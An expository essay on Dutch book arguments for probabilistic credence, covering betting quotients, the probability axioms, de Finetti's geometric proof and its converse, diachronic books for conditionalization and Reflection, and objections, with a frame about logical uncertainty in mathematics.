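# Dutch book arguments for probabilistic belief and their extension to logical uncertainty

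## Degrees of belief, bets and formal proof

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money for whoever takes them, however things turn out. Dutch book arguments use such bets to defend rules about rational belief. The best known defends the rule that degrees of belief should behave like probabilities. This argument works well for uncertainty about coins, dice and the weather, but less well for mathematics, where a person can be unsure of something that enough careful thought would settle.

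*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a computer that prints either 0 or 1 to separate two kinds of uncertainty. If the computer prints the result of a coin toss that nobody in the room saw, an observer who knows the program perfectly still cannot tell what will appear on the screen. Suppose instead that the program prints 1 if the quadrillionth decimal digit of π is even and 0 if it is odd. Nothing outside the program affects the result, but even an observer who has read every line doesn't know the answer, because nobody has run the calculation. The record described in Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) is 314 trillion digits, less than a third of the way there.

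Uncertainty about the coin is empirical, because someone has to look at it to learn how it landed. Uncertainty about the digit is logical, because reasoning or computation alone would remove it. Most people would put both chances at one half, though it is harder to say why for the digit. Mathematicians suspect that π is normal, which means that every block of digits appears with its expected long-run frequency, but as Eurasia Review's *Pi* notes, nobody has proved it. Even a proof would not determine this particular digit, because normality only describes long-run frequencies.

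The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti first developed the betting argument for probability in the 1920s and 1930s. The usual versions require the reasoner to be certain of every logical truth, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues trace objections to this requirement back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Perhaps a weaker version, which limits the bookmaker's powers of calculation as well as the reasoner's, can still be used to judge which degrees of belief in unproved sentences are reasonable. Assessing that possibility requires some terms from betting and logic.

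### Credences as prices

A credence is a degree of belief in a sentence, written as a number from 0 (certainty that the sentence is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). These endpoints are a convention, and a scale from 0 to 100 would work as well. It is harder to say what makes someone's credence 0.7 rather than 0.6. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this problem to measuring mass. A lump of iron has a mass of two kilograms because it balances two standard kilograms on a scale, and bets can be used to assign numbers to credences in a similar way.

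A ticket on a sentence is a bet that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. For someone whose credence in the sentence is *x*, the ticket's expected payoff is *x* × $1 + (1 − *x*) × $0, or *x* dollars. She should want to buy the ticket for less than that and sell it for more. She is indifferent at exactly *x* dollars, so that price gives her credence.

Selling a ticket means taking the money now and owing $1 if the sentence turns out true. Suppose Ann sells a ticket on *A* for 30 cents. She loses 70 cents if *A* is true and gains 30 cents if it is false. Buying a ticket on "not *A*" for 70 cents would have given her the same result in both cases. In general, selling a ticket on *A* at price *x* is equivalent to buying one on "not *A*" at 1 − *x*, so bets against a sentence need no separate theory.

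Bets can be larger than a dollar. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) puts the rule as a fraction: someone whose credence is X/Y should treat as fair a bet that costs X dollars and pays Y dollars if the claim is true. With a credence of 3/4, that means paying $3 for the chance of getting $4 back. The amount that comes back if the sentence is true is the stake, *S*. The price is some fraction *q* of the stake, and *q* has the name "betting quotient". The net results for a bet on a sentence *H* with stake *S* at price *qS* are:

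| *H* | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| True | *S* − *qS* | *qS* − *S* |
| False | −*qS* | *qS* |

If *q* is 0.3 and the stake is $10, the buyer pays $3, and finishes $7 ahead if *H* is true and $3 behind if it is false. The seller's results are the same with the signs reversed. To someone whose credence in *H* is *q*, the buyer's average gain is

*q*(*S* − *qS*) + (1 − *q*)(−*qS*) = 0,

and so is the seller's, whatever the stake. A bet is fair at an agent's credences when this average is zero. Each bet in a Dutch book is fair in this sense, and the loss appears only when they are added together.

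De Finetti identified credences with betting quotients. Many philosophers now think this is too crude, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* eventually rejects it too, but prices are still a convenient way to write credences down.

### The probability axioms

Write P(*A*) for the credence that some agent gives to the sentence *A*, and *A* ∨ *B* for "*A* or *B*". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an entry by Susan Vineberg, gives the axioms in this form:

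1. P(*A*) ≥ 0 for every sentence *A*.
2. P(*A*) = 1 if *A* is a tautology.
3. P(*A* ∨ *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B*) if *A* and *B* are incompatible, that is, if they cannot both be true.

Probabilism is the thesis that rational credences obey these rules. If Ann gives credence 0.1 to "the digit is a 7" and 0.1 to "the digit is a 3", the third axiom requires her to give 0.2 to "the digit is a 7 or a 3". Applied repeatedly, the axiom covers any finite number of alternatives, but not infinitely many.

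Two consequences of the axioms come up constantly. The first is that P(*A*) + P(not *A*) = 1, because *A* and "not *A*" are incompatible and "*A* or not *A*" is a tautology. Neither term can be negative, so neither can be more than 1, which is why the axioms need no separate upper limit. The second is that nobody who obeys the axioms is more confident of a sentence than of something that follows from it. If *B* follows from *A*, then *A* and "not *B*" are incompatible, so P(*A*) + P(not *B*) equals the credence in "*A* or not *B*", which is at most 1. Since P(not *B*) is 1 − P(*B*), it follows that P(*A*) ≤ P(*B*). This holds even if nobody has yet worked out that *B* follows from *A*.

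The strength of the axioms depends on which version of the second one is used. Vineberg distinguishes three, each requiring certainty about a larger class of truths than the last.

The weakest version covers tautologies in the strict sense, the truths of propositional logic. Propositional logic is the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if", and it treats the rest of a sentence as unanalysed blocks. "The digit is even or it is not" is a tautology because it is true whether "the digit is even" is true or false.

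The second version of the axiom covers all logical truths. Vineberg illustrates the difference with "if *b* has *F*, then something has *F*". One instance is "if 7 is prime, then something is prime", which cannot be false. Propositional logic represents this sentence only as "if *P*, then *Q*", a form that many false sentences share. Explaining why it must be true requires first-order logic, which adds "every" and "some". Someone with credence 0.9 in the sentence violates the second version but not the first.

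The strongest version of the second axiom covers every necessary truth, including some that the weaker versions leave out, such as "nothing is both red and green all over". That sentence could not have been false, but its logical form does not guarantee its truth. Replacing "green" with "round" makes it false, since a red ball is both red and round. The original is true because of a fact about colours. Each widening of the second axiom also widens the third, because more pairs of sentences then count as incompatible.

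### Theories, proofs and what they leave open

A theory is a set of axioms and everything that can be proved from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Cockburn (2013), in *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, states Peano's axioms in plain words. Zero is a number, and every number has an immediate successor. Zero is not the successor of anything, and numbers with equal successors are equal. The last axiom is induction: any set of numbers that contains zero and the successor of each of its members contains every number. The formal theory replaces this axiom about sets with one induction axiom for each property its language can express, and adds rules for addition and multiplication.

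A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule. The axioms for addition, for instance, are that *x* + 0 = *x* and that *x* plus the successor of *y* is the successor of *x* + *y*. Since 1 is the successor of 0, the sum 1 + 1 is the successor of 1 + 0, which is the successor of 1, or 2.

A proof can be checked mechanically, but finding one can take more than a century. The Riemann hypothesis, conjectured in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. *Logical Induction* opens with it as an example of an unproved sentence with a good deal of evidence behind it, but it is no longer unproved. In November 2026, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude,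 released a proof 17 million lines long. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step, and independent mathematicians had run several checkers over it by the next day. The hypothesis was just as true before the proof, but people had less reason to be sure of it.

The quadrillionth digit of π is a simpler example of the same thing. Peano arithmetic can reproduce the calculation step by step, so there is a proof either that the digit is even or that it is odd, although nobody has written it out. The strongest reading of the second axiom requires credence 1 in whichever answer is correct, because truths of arithmetic are necessary. The middle reading requires credence 1 only in truths of pure logic, and a statement about the digits of π is not one. But a proof uses only finitely many axioms, so "if these axioms hold, the digit is even" (or "odd", whichever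 is correct) *is* a truth of pure logic. An agent who is certain of the axioms must therefore also be certain whether the digit is even or odd.

A sentence is independent of a theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some statements of its own language undecided (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). He also showed, in his second incompleteness theorem, that no such system can prove its own consistency. So Peano arithmetic does not prove "Peano arithmetic is consistent", and since its theorems are all true of the numbers, it does not refute that sentence either. Adding the sentence as a new axiom gives a stronger theory, which also cannot prove its own consistency.

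As philosophers discuss it, logical uncertainty covers both a digit that a long enough calculation would settle and a sentence that the accepted axioms neither prove nor disprove.

### Computable, and computable in a reasonable time

A question is computable if some step-by-step procedure always finishes and gives the right answer. Whether the *n*th digit of π is even is computable. Whether a sentence is a tautology is also computable, because a procedure can list every combination of truth values for the sentence's simple parts and check whether the sentence is true in all of them. Whether a sentence is logically valid is not computable in general. The encyclopedia article *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* lists this theorem, which Alonzo Church proved in 1936, among the corollaries of Gödel's result.

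A partial substitute is a program that goes through all possible proofs in order of length and prints each theorem it finds. Every theorem of Peano arithmetic will eventually appear. But if a sentence has not yet appeared, the output doesn't show whether a proof will come later or does not exist.

Some computable questions take too long to answer in practice, and the usual dividing line is polynomial time. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs on an input of size *n* is at most a constant times some fixed power of *n*. Long multiplication runs in polynomial time, because multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² single-digit multiplications, or 10,000 for 100-digit numbers. Testing for a tautology by listing every combination of truth values does not, because *n* simple parts give 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 parts.

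Garrabrant and colleagues apply the idea to infinite sequences, and call a sequence efficiently computable if a program can produce its *n*th member in a number of steps polynomial in *n*. They chose the polynomial limit largely because it is mathematically convenient, and stricter limits would also fit their framework. An efficiently computable sequence can still take a long time to compute in practice. The digits of π form such a sequence, and the record computation of 314 trillion digits took a single server nearly 110 days. At that pace, reaching the quadrillionth digit would take about a year, although its position can be written down in a few seconds.

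### Worlds

A "world" is an assignment of true or false to every sentence of a language. Philosophers usually reserve the word for logically consistent assignments. Garrabrant and colleagues drop that restriction because a reasoner with limited time cannot immediately tell which assignments are inconsistent, and they acknowledge that their usage is nonstandard. In this broader sense, a world can make "the digit is even" and "the digit is not even" both true.

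Narrower sets of worlds come from imposing conditions. A world is propositionally consistent if it respects "not", "and", "or" and "if", so that it makes "*A* and *B*" true exactly when it makes both parts true, and so on. It is consistent with a theory if no contradiction can be proved from the theory's axioms together with everything the world makes true and the negation of everything it makes false. Four sentences show how the sets differ:

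| Sentence | All worlds | Propositionally consistent worlds | Worlds consistent with Peano arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit is even or it is not | varies | always true | always true |
| If 7 is prime, something is prime | varies | varies | always true |
| The quadrillionth digit of π is even | varies | varies | the same in all, but nobody knows which |
| Peano arithmetic is consistent | varies | varies | varies |

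The second row may look odd. In a propositionally consistent world, "7 is prime" can be true and "something is prime" false, because the rules for "not", "and", "or" and "if" don't connect the two sentences. "1 + 1 = 2" can be false for the same reason.

The claim that a group of bets loses money "however things turn out" means that it loses in every world in some set, and the claim is incomplete unless it specifies the set. A reasoner can check by computer whether a finite piece of a world is propositionally consistent with a finite list of sentences, but no general procedure can determine whether that piece is consistent with Peano arithmetic.

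## The Dutch book theorem, its converse and its extension over time

The Dutch book theorem is that anyone whose credences violate the probability axioms is open to a Dutch book, and the converse theorem is that nobody whose credences obey the axioms is. These mathematical results don't settle whether being open to a guaranteed loss is irrational. They also concern only credences held at a single time. A later argument, from the 1970s, uses bets placed at different times to criticise some ways of revising credences.

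### Ramsey and de Finetti

In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, Ramsey set out axioms for rational preference and showed, as his main result, that anyone who satisfies them can be described as having degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. He added that someone who broke those laws would choose differently depending on how the options were put to him, and "could have a book made against him by a cunning bettor". He did not construct such a book. Vineberg says that Ramsey made the remark only in passing and that philosophers still disagree about what he meant to show with it.

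De Finetti, who had probably not read Ramsey yet, based his argument on betting. His 1931 paper is in Italian and mostly in prose, and *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti’s early contributions* (Maggis, 2023) translates the key passage. De Finetti begins with the objection that what a person will pay for a bet may depend on her attitude to risk as well as on how strongly she believes. He accepts this for a single bet, so he instead imagines someone running a betting bank, who names a price for each event and must then take any bet at that price, in either direction. If she could only sell bets, she could protect herself by charging a lot, and if she could only buy them, by offering little. Because she must do both, neither strategy is safe, and an opponent who notices that her prices break the laws of probability can be certain of winning money from her.

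De Finetti called a person coherent if her prices give nobody this chance. His theorem, in modern terms, is that prices are coherent exactly when they are finitely additive probabilities, that is, when they obey the three axioms. Maggis supplies a complete and readable proof, having found none in the literature. In a longer work of 1937, de Finetti presented the mathematics and the philosophy together.

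### A book for each axiom

Suppose a weather station logs each day as exactly one of rain, snow or dry, so there are three possible worlds for tomorrow's entry. Ann has credences about the entry. A bookie knows her credences but knows no more about the weather than she does.

The first axiom forbids negative credences. If Ann's credence in rain is −0.1, her fair price for a ticket on rain is minus 10 cents. Selling the ticket at that price means she pays the bookie 10 cents to take it. She loses $0.10 if it doesn't rain and $1.10 if it does, because she then owes him a dollar as well.

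The second axiom requires credence 1 in a tautology. If Ann's credence in "it will rain or it will not" is 0.9, she will sell a ticket on it for 90 cents and then have to pay out a dollar. If her credence is 1.2, she will buy the ticket from the bookie for $1.20 and get a dollar back.

Additivity takes three bets. Let Ann's credences be 0.5 in rain, 0.3 in snow and 0.7 in "rain or snow". Rain and snow exclude each other, so the last number should have been 0.8. The bookie sells her a ticket on rain for 50 cents and a ticket on snow for 30 cents, and buys a ticket on "rain or snow" from her for 70 cents. Her net results are:

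| Entry in the log | Ticket on rain (bought) | Ticket on snow (bought) | Ticket on "rain or snow" (sold) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +$0.50 | −$0.30 | −$0.30 | −$0.10 |
| Snow | −$0.50 | +$0.70 | −$0.30 | −$0.10 |
| Dry | −$0.50 | −$0.30 | +$0.70 | −$0.10 |

Tickets on rain and on snow together pay the same as a ticket on "rain or snow", so Ann has bought for 80 cents the same payoff she sold for 70. If her credence in "rain or snow" had been 0.9, the bookie would have reversed every bet, and she would have sold for 80 cents what she bought for 90. In general, she loses the difference between her credence in "rain or snow" and the sum of her credences in rain and in snow.

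The book for each of the first two axioms is a single bet. The book for additivity needs the extra assumption that someone who finds several bets fair one at a time should also find them fair as a package. In *Bayesian epistemology II*, Pettigrew (2012) lists this "package principle" as a separate premise of the argument.

### The general proof

A geometrical proof also produces all of these books, using a single method. The blog post *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* credits the idea to de Finetti.

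Given a finite list of sentences, we can write each world as a row of numbers, with 1 for each true sentence and 0 for each false one. For the sentences "rain", "snow" and "rain or snow", in that order, the three worlds are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). Ann's credences form the row (0.5, 0.3, 0.7). A book of bets is a row *S* of stakes, one for each sentence, where a negative stake means that she sells the bet instead of buying it.

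For two rows *S* and *c*, *S*·*c* denotes the sum of the products of their entries, *S*₁*c*₁ + *S*₂*c*₂ + ⋯. If *c* is the row of credences, the agent pays *S*·*c* for the whole book. In a world *w* she receives *S*·*w*, so her net gain is *S*·(*w* − *c*). The book is a Dutch book if her net gain is negative for every *w*.

We can give each world a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1, and take the weighted average of the rows. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the worlds. For two worlds it is the line segment between two points, and for Ann's three worlds it is a triangle.

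If an agent has a credence in every combination of her sentences, she obeys the axioms exactly when her credences lie in the hull. Credences in the hull obey the axioms because each propositionally consistent world does when its 0s and 1s are read as credences, and so does any weighted average of such worlds. For the converse, we assume that she obeys the axioms. Each world has a sentence that is true only in that world, such as "rain and not snow". Her credences in these sentences can serve as weights because they are not negative and add up to 1. By additivity, her credence in any sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it is true, so her credences are the weighted average of the worlds.

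We still have to find a losing book for every point outside the hull. The simplest case is an agent with credence 0.6 in *A* and 0.6 in "not *A*". If we plot the credence in *A* horizontally and the credence in "not *A*" vertically, the two worlds are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The hull is the segment joining them, where the two credences add up to 1. The agent is at (0.6, 0.6), and the nearest point on the segment is its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). The arrow from the midpoint to the agent runs 0.1 to the right and 0.1 up. These two distances are the stakes, so in the losing book she buys equal bets on *A* and on "not *A*". If each winning bet returns a dollar, she spends $1.20 on the two bets and gets $1 back, losing 20 cents in both worlds. For an agent at (0.4, 0.4), the arrow points down and to the left, so the stakes are negative and she sells both bets.

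With more sentences the construction is the same. Let *p* be the point of the hull nearest to the credences *c*, and let the stakes be *s* = *c* − *p*. Consider the flat surface through *p* at right angles to *s*. (It is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three, and the general name is a hyperplane.) No world can be on the same side of it as *c*. If some world *w* were, then a short step from *p* towards *w* would stay inside the hull and end up closer to *c* than *p* is, but *p* was supposed to be the nearest point. In symbols, *s*·(*w* − *p*) is at most 0 for every world. The agent's net gain is therefore

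*s*·(*w* − *c*) = *s*·(*w* − *p*) − *s*·(*c* − *p*) ≤ −|*s*|²,

where |*s*| is the distance from her credences to the hull. She loses at least |*s*|² in every world, and the bookie can raise the loss to any amount by multiplying the stakes.

We can check this with Ann's weather credences, (0.5, 0.3, 0.7). At every point of the triangle, the third number is the sum of the first two. Ann's first two credences add up to 0.8, not 0.7, so her point lies just outside the triangle. The nearest point of the triangle is about (0.467, 0.267, 0.733). Subtracting it from Ann's credences gives stakes of roughly 3.3 cents each on rain and snow, and minus 3.3 cents on "rain or snow". Multiplying these stakes by 30 gives the book in the table.

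The proof assumes a finite list of sentences, but the theorem also holds for infinitely many, because any violation of the axioms involves at most three sentences and a bookie can bet on those alone. The step that finds the stakes works even if some worlds are inconsistent. Consistency is needed only to link the hull to the axioms, because the truth values in a world where *A* is true and "*A* or *B*" is false would themselves violate additivity.

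### The converse, and the bets it leaves out

If people who obey the axioms were just as exposed to sure losses, the threat of a sure loss would be no reason to obey them, a point Vineberg credits to the philosopher Alan Hájek. The argument for probabilism therefore needs the converse theorem. If an agent's betting quotients obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those quotients loses her money in every world. John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman proved this independently in 1955.

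The geometry gives a short proof. If *c* is in the hull, it is a weighted average of the worlds. For any book *S*, averaging the agent's net gains *S*·(*w* − *c*) with the same weights gives *S*·(*c* − *c*) = 0. Losses in every world cannot average to zero, so she at least breaks even in some world. *Probabilism*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, makes the same point with expected payoffs. If each bet in a set has an expected gain of zero or more, so does the whole set, which therefore cannot lose for certain.

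The theorem protects an agent from sure loss only if "sure" means in every world that the axioms use. An agent can obey the weakest version of the second axiom and still give credence 0.9 to "if 7 is prime, something is prime". If she sells a $1 ticket on that sentence for 90 cents, she will certainly lose 10 cents. The sentence is false in some propositionally consistent worlds, where she would gain, so she is coherent over that set of worlds. But nobody will ever settle a bet in a world where the sentence is false.

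The bet must also not change her credences. *Probabilism* gives the example of someone who is almost sure he will not buy any bets today. A ticket on "I will not buy any bets today" seems to him worth nearly a dollar, but buying it makes the sentence false. He loses whatever he pays, even if his credences are coherent.

Finally, the number of bets must be finite. Vann McGee showed in 1999 that if there is no upper limit to how much an agent can value an outcome, and infinitely many possibilities remain open to her, then there is an infinite series of bets that together guarantee a loss, even though she expects to gain from each one. Almost everyone with an open mind about an infinite question is in that position, so exposure to such series cannot separate reasonable credences from unreasonable ones. But Vineberg points out that anyone who restricts the bets to exclude these series must still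 explain why safety from the remaining bets matters so much.

A coherent agent may also accept a bet that can lose and cannot win. Suppose Ann is certain it will rain, although snow is possible. She considers a dollar a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, but at that price she can at best get her money back. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* states a stronger converse that would exclude such bets, but it is false as stated, since Ann's credences obey the axioms. To exclude them, an agent must give positive credence to every world. Economists require this in the theory of asset prices. They call a bet that might win and cannot lose an arbitrage, and Maggis shows that coherence is a weaker condition than the absence of arbitrage.

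### How much freedom coherence leaves

The Dutch book theorem rarely fixes a credence by itself. De Finetti showed what range of credences it allows in what he called the fundamental theorem of prevision. Given coherent prices for some bets, the coherent prices for a new bet form an interval. The lower end is the highest price of any combination of the old bets that never pays more than the new one, and the upper end is the lowest price of any combination that never pays less.

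Suppose an agent's credences are 0.5 in *A* and 0.7 in *B*, and the two sentences are logically independent. A ticket on "*A* and *B*" never pays more than a ticket on *A*, so its price can be at most 50 cents. It also never pays less than a ticket on *A* plus a ticket on *B* minus a dollar, so its price must be at least 50 + 70 − 100 = 20 cents. Any price from 20 to 50 cents is coherent. If her price is 60 cents, the bookie sells her the ticket and buys one on *A* from her for 50 cents, and she loses at least 10 cents in every world. If her price is 10 cents, he buys the ticket from her and sells her one on *A* and one on *B*. She then pays a net $1.10 for a combination of bets that returns at most a dollar, so she again loses at least 10 cents.

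### Countable additivity

Countable additivity extends the third axiom to infinite lists: if a sentence can be true in infinitely many mutually exclusive ways, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the credence in it must be the sum of the credences in those ways. Suppose that somebody will draw a positive whole number and that Ann has no reason to favour any number over another. She cannot give them all the same positive credence, because enough of them would add up to more than 1. So she gives each number 0, although she is certain that some number will be drawn. Countable additivity forbids this, and her credences expose her to a kind of Dutch book, in which she sells a ticket on every number for nothing and must pay a dollar on whichever is drawn. But this takes infinitely many bets, and if she sold only finitely many tickets, she would lose nothing when any other number was drawn. As Vineberg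 notes, nobody could place and settle infinitely many bets, so the loss is purely theoretical. Both de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage refused to make countable additivity a requirement on belief. Maggis gives an example with a single bet, on a random number greater than 0 and at most 1, which pays that number in dollars. Someone who sells it for nothing always loses, but she could lose less than any positive amount we name. De Finetti's definition of incoherence requires a sure loss of at least some fixed positive amount, so a price of zero is coherent, though no countably additive probability would give it.

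### Planning to change one's mind

All the bets so far are placed at one time, but much of what people want from a theory of belief concerns how their beliefs should change when they learn something. The usual rule is conditionalization. The credence in *A* given *E*, written P(*A*|*E*), is P(*A* and *E*) divided by P(*E*). Someone who conditionalizes and learns *E*, and nothing more, takes her old P(*A*|*E*) as her new credence in *A*.

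The philosopher David Lewis found a Dutch book against people who plan to update their beliefs by a rule other than conditionalization. In the introduction he added to *Why conditionalize?* in 1997, Lewis recalls writing the argument in 1972 as a course handout. He thought it was already well known but couldn't find it in print. Paul Teller published it in 1973 with Lewis's permission.

Let *E* be "the barometer will fall by this evening" and *A* be "it will rain tomorrow". At noon Ann's credence in *E* is 0.5 and her credence in *A* given *E* is 0.8. But she plans to have a credence of only 0.6 in rain if she sees the barometer fall. The bookie, who knows about the plan, sells her two bets at noon:

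- a ticket on rain for 80 cents, with a full refund if the barometer doesn't fall
- a bet that pays 20 cents if the barometer falls, for 10 cents

Both are fair at her credences. The refundable ticket combines two ordinary bets. One pays a dollar if *A* and *E* are both true, and costs 40 cents because P(*A* and *E*) is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The other pays 80 cents if *E* is false, and also costs 40 cents.

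If the barometer falls, the bookie returns in the evening and buys back the ticket on rain. Ann's credence in rain is now 0.6, so she accepts 60 cents for it.

| Barometer | Ticket on rain | Bet on the barometer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | −$0.80 + $0.60 = −$0.20 | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Does not fall | refunded, $0 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

Whether it rains makes no difference, because by then Ann no longer holds the ticket. Without the bet on the barometer, she would lose 20 cents if the barometer fell and nothing otherwise. The bet spreads that loss over both cases. In general, if her planned credence is *q*, she loses (P(*A*|*E*) − *q*) × P(*E*). If *q* is larger than P(*A*|*E*), the bookie reverses the bets.

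A conditionalizer is safe from this. Her present credence in any sentence is the average of the credences she plans to have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each piece of evidence is. A bet that will be fair in the evening therefore has an expected gain of zero at noon, and so does any combination of noon and evening bets. Vineberg credits the converse theorem for conditionalization to the philosopher Brian Skyrms (1987).

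### What the argument assumes about learning

Lewis's book requires that Ann know in advance what she might learn. The possibilities must exclude each other and cover every case, and she must learn exactly the one that is true and become certain of it. If the barometer falls but Ann forgets to look, her plan doesn't cover that case, so the bookie can't count on buying the ticket back for 60 cents. Keeping it would leave her 30 cents ahead if it rains and 70 cents behind if it doesn't, so her loss is no longer certain. Similarly, if she sees the barometer fall and also hears a forecast, she has learned more than *E*, and her plan for learning *E* alone no longer determines her price.

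Requiring Ann to become certain of her evidence is also a strong demand. She might glimpse the barometer in poor light and become only 90% sure that it has fallen. For such cases, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule that keeps the old conditional credences and weights them by the new credences in the evidence. If P(*A*|*E*) is 0.8 and P(*A*|not *E*) is 0.2, her new credence in rain should be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. In 1980, Brad Armendt constructed a Dutch book against anyone whose updating rule conflicts with Jeffrey's.

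The bookie must also know the plan at noon, because it determines which side of each bet he should take. Bas van Fraassen pointed out in 1989 that the bookie cannot construct a Dutch book against a person who has no plan and simply ends up with a credence of 0.6. Vineberg explains that the bookie can sometimes succeed without a firm commitment to a plan, by adding a side bet that he wins if she departs from it. But she must still have a definite credence that she will change her mind in a particular way. So the argument is evidence against adopting a rival rule in advance, but not evidence that failing to conditionalize is itself a mistake.

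Intuitive credences in sentences of the form "if *A*, then *B*" sometimes seem to conflict with conditionalization, and so to expose anyone who plans to update in line with them to Lewis's Dutch book. In *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating*, McNamara and Zhang argue that Lewis's proof contains a hidden assumption, and that without it these credences may not be open to a Dutch book.

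### Reflection

In 1984 van Fraassen proposed a principle about trusting one's future opinions, called Reflection. Write P*ₜ*(*A*) for the credence that an agent will have in *A* at some later time *t*. Reflection requires that

P(*A* | P*ₜ*(*A*) = *r*) = *r*.

So on the supposition that she will be 60% confident of rain this evening, Ann should be 60% confident of rain now.

Within the tidy picture of evidence, Reflection is another form of conditionalization. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* restates it as two conditions. An agent must plan to be certain of whatever she learns, and her present credences must lie in the convex hull of the credences she plans to have. If they lie outside it, the proof of the Dutch book theorem, with planned credences in place of worlds, gives a book of bets that she will price lower in the evening than at noon, whatever she learns. She buys the book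 at noon, sells it in the evening and loses the difference.

Suppose that at noon Ann thinks the barometer is as likely to fall as not. Her credence in rain is 0.8 conditional on a fall and 0.2 conditional on no fall, so her overall credence in rain is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. But she plans to adopt a credence of 0.6 if the barometer falls and 0.2 if it does not, and these average 0.4. She pays 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and sells the bookie, for 20 cents, a bet that pays him 40 cents if the barometer falls. If it falls, she pays him 40 cents and sells her ticket for 60. If it does not, she sells her ticket for 20. She loses 10 cents either way.

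But van Fraassen's principle also applies to credences that have nothing to do with evidence, and there it is much less plausible. In an example by William Talbott, a woman is 99% sure that she had spaghetti for dinner last night, and she did. She eats spaghetti about one night in ten, and a year from now she will have forgotten this dinner, so she can predict that her credence in having eaten spaghetti that night will be 0.1. Given that prediction, Reflection would require her credence to be 0.1 now, when she can still remember the meal. David Christensen's example is a drug that will make someone who has just taken it believe in an hour that he can fly. *Diachronic Rationality* (1992) gives a more familiar example, in which Reflection would require you to suppose that if you become sure after ten drinks that you can drive safely, you will be right.

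The book against these people works in the same way as Lewis's. It replaces *E* with "my credence in *A* at time *t* will be *r*", and the same bets produce a sure loss for anyone whose conditional credence is higher than *r*. The woman who ate spaghetti would buy a ticket now for about 99 cents and sell it next year for 10 cents, losing about 89 cents, even though she seems entirely reasonable.

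Christopher Hitchcock's explanation is that the bookie has an unfair advantage, because he remembers the first round of bets and the bettor doesn't. If she did, she could work out from them what she used to believe. Vineberg objects that this doesn't explain the drug case, because the drug leaves memory intact. R. A. Briggs proposed a test to separate Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that reveal only doubt about one's own future judgement, and placed the Dutch book for Reflection in the second group. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* rejects the test for setting the standard of coherence too high and misclassifying some cases of self-doubt.

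*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) attributes the difference between the Dutch books for Reflection and conditionalization to what the bookie must observe. To exploit a violation of Reflection, he must know exactly when the agent's credence has reached *r*, which amounts to infallible access to her state of mind. If he can be wrong about that, an agent who obeys the axioms and conditionalizes is no longer exposed to a sure loss, even if she violates Reflection. He can still guarantee a loss for an agent who follows a rule other than conditionalization.

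## Does a guaranteed loss show that a belief is irrational?

The woman who remembers last night's spaghetti stands to lose 89 cents for certain, and nothing is wrong with her beliefs. So a sure loss does not by itself show that somebody is irrational, and the Dutch book argument for probabilism needs premises that connect the two. We can write it out as follows:

1. An agent's credence in a sentence fixes the price at which she should find a ticket on it fair.
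2. If she should find each of several bets fair, she should find them fair together.
3. So, by the Dutch book theorem, if her credences violate the axioms, there is a set of bets that she should find acceptable and that is sure to lose her money.
4. It is irrational to have credences that make a sure loss acceptable when other credences would not.
5. By the converse theorem, credences that obey the axioms never make a sure loss acceptable.
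6. So rational credences obey the axioms.

Nobody disputes the two theorems, once we fix the set of worlds and the permitted bets. The disputes are about the rest.

### Do credences fix prices?

Premise 1 is about the price Ann should find fair, not what she will do, so it can still be true even though she can refuse to bet and is unlikely to meet a bookie who knows her credences. Vineberg notes that some presentations strengthen the premise to say that the agent will take any bet at her price. That would tie incoherence more closely to losing money, but it is false of almost everybody.

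A related worry is that Ann is only indifferent to a fair bet, so she has no particular reason to take it. The bookie can give her one by offering better prices. At fair prices, she loses 10 cents over the three weather bets. If he improves each price by 2 cents, for example by selling her the ticket on rain for 48 cents instead of 50, she expects to gain from every bet but still loses 4 cents in total. Pettigrew's *Should we agree?* (2022) uses this form of the premise, which says that an agent should be prepared to pay any price *below* her credence times the stake.

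Betting for money causes further problems. Someone with credence 3/4 in a sentence should, by premise 1, think it fair to risk $300 on it for the chance of gaining $100. If the $300 is all she has, she would be foolish to take the bet, because losing everything would hurt her far more than an extra $100 would help. De Finetti wanted to keep the stakes small for this reason, but Ramsey had already noticed that people have a "reluctance to bother with trifles", so the stakes can't be too small either. Darrell Rowbottom pointed out in 2007 that even at moderate stakes, buying a bet is not quite the reverse of selling one. The seller gets her money now and may have to pay later, whereas the buyer pays now and may collect later. Someone who likes to have her money early could therefore sell a ticket for 60 cents but refuse to buy it at that price, without any change in what she believes.

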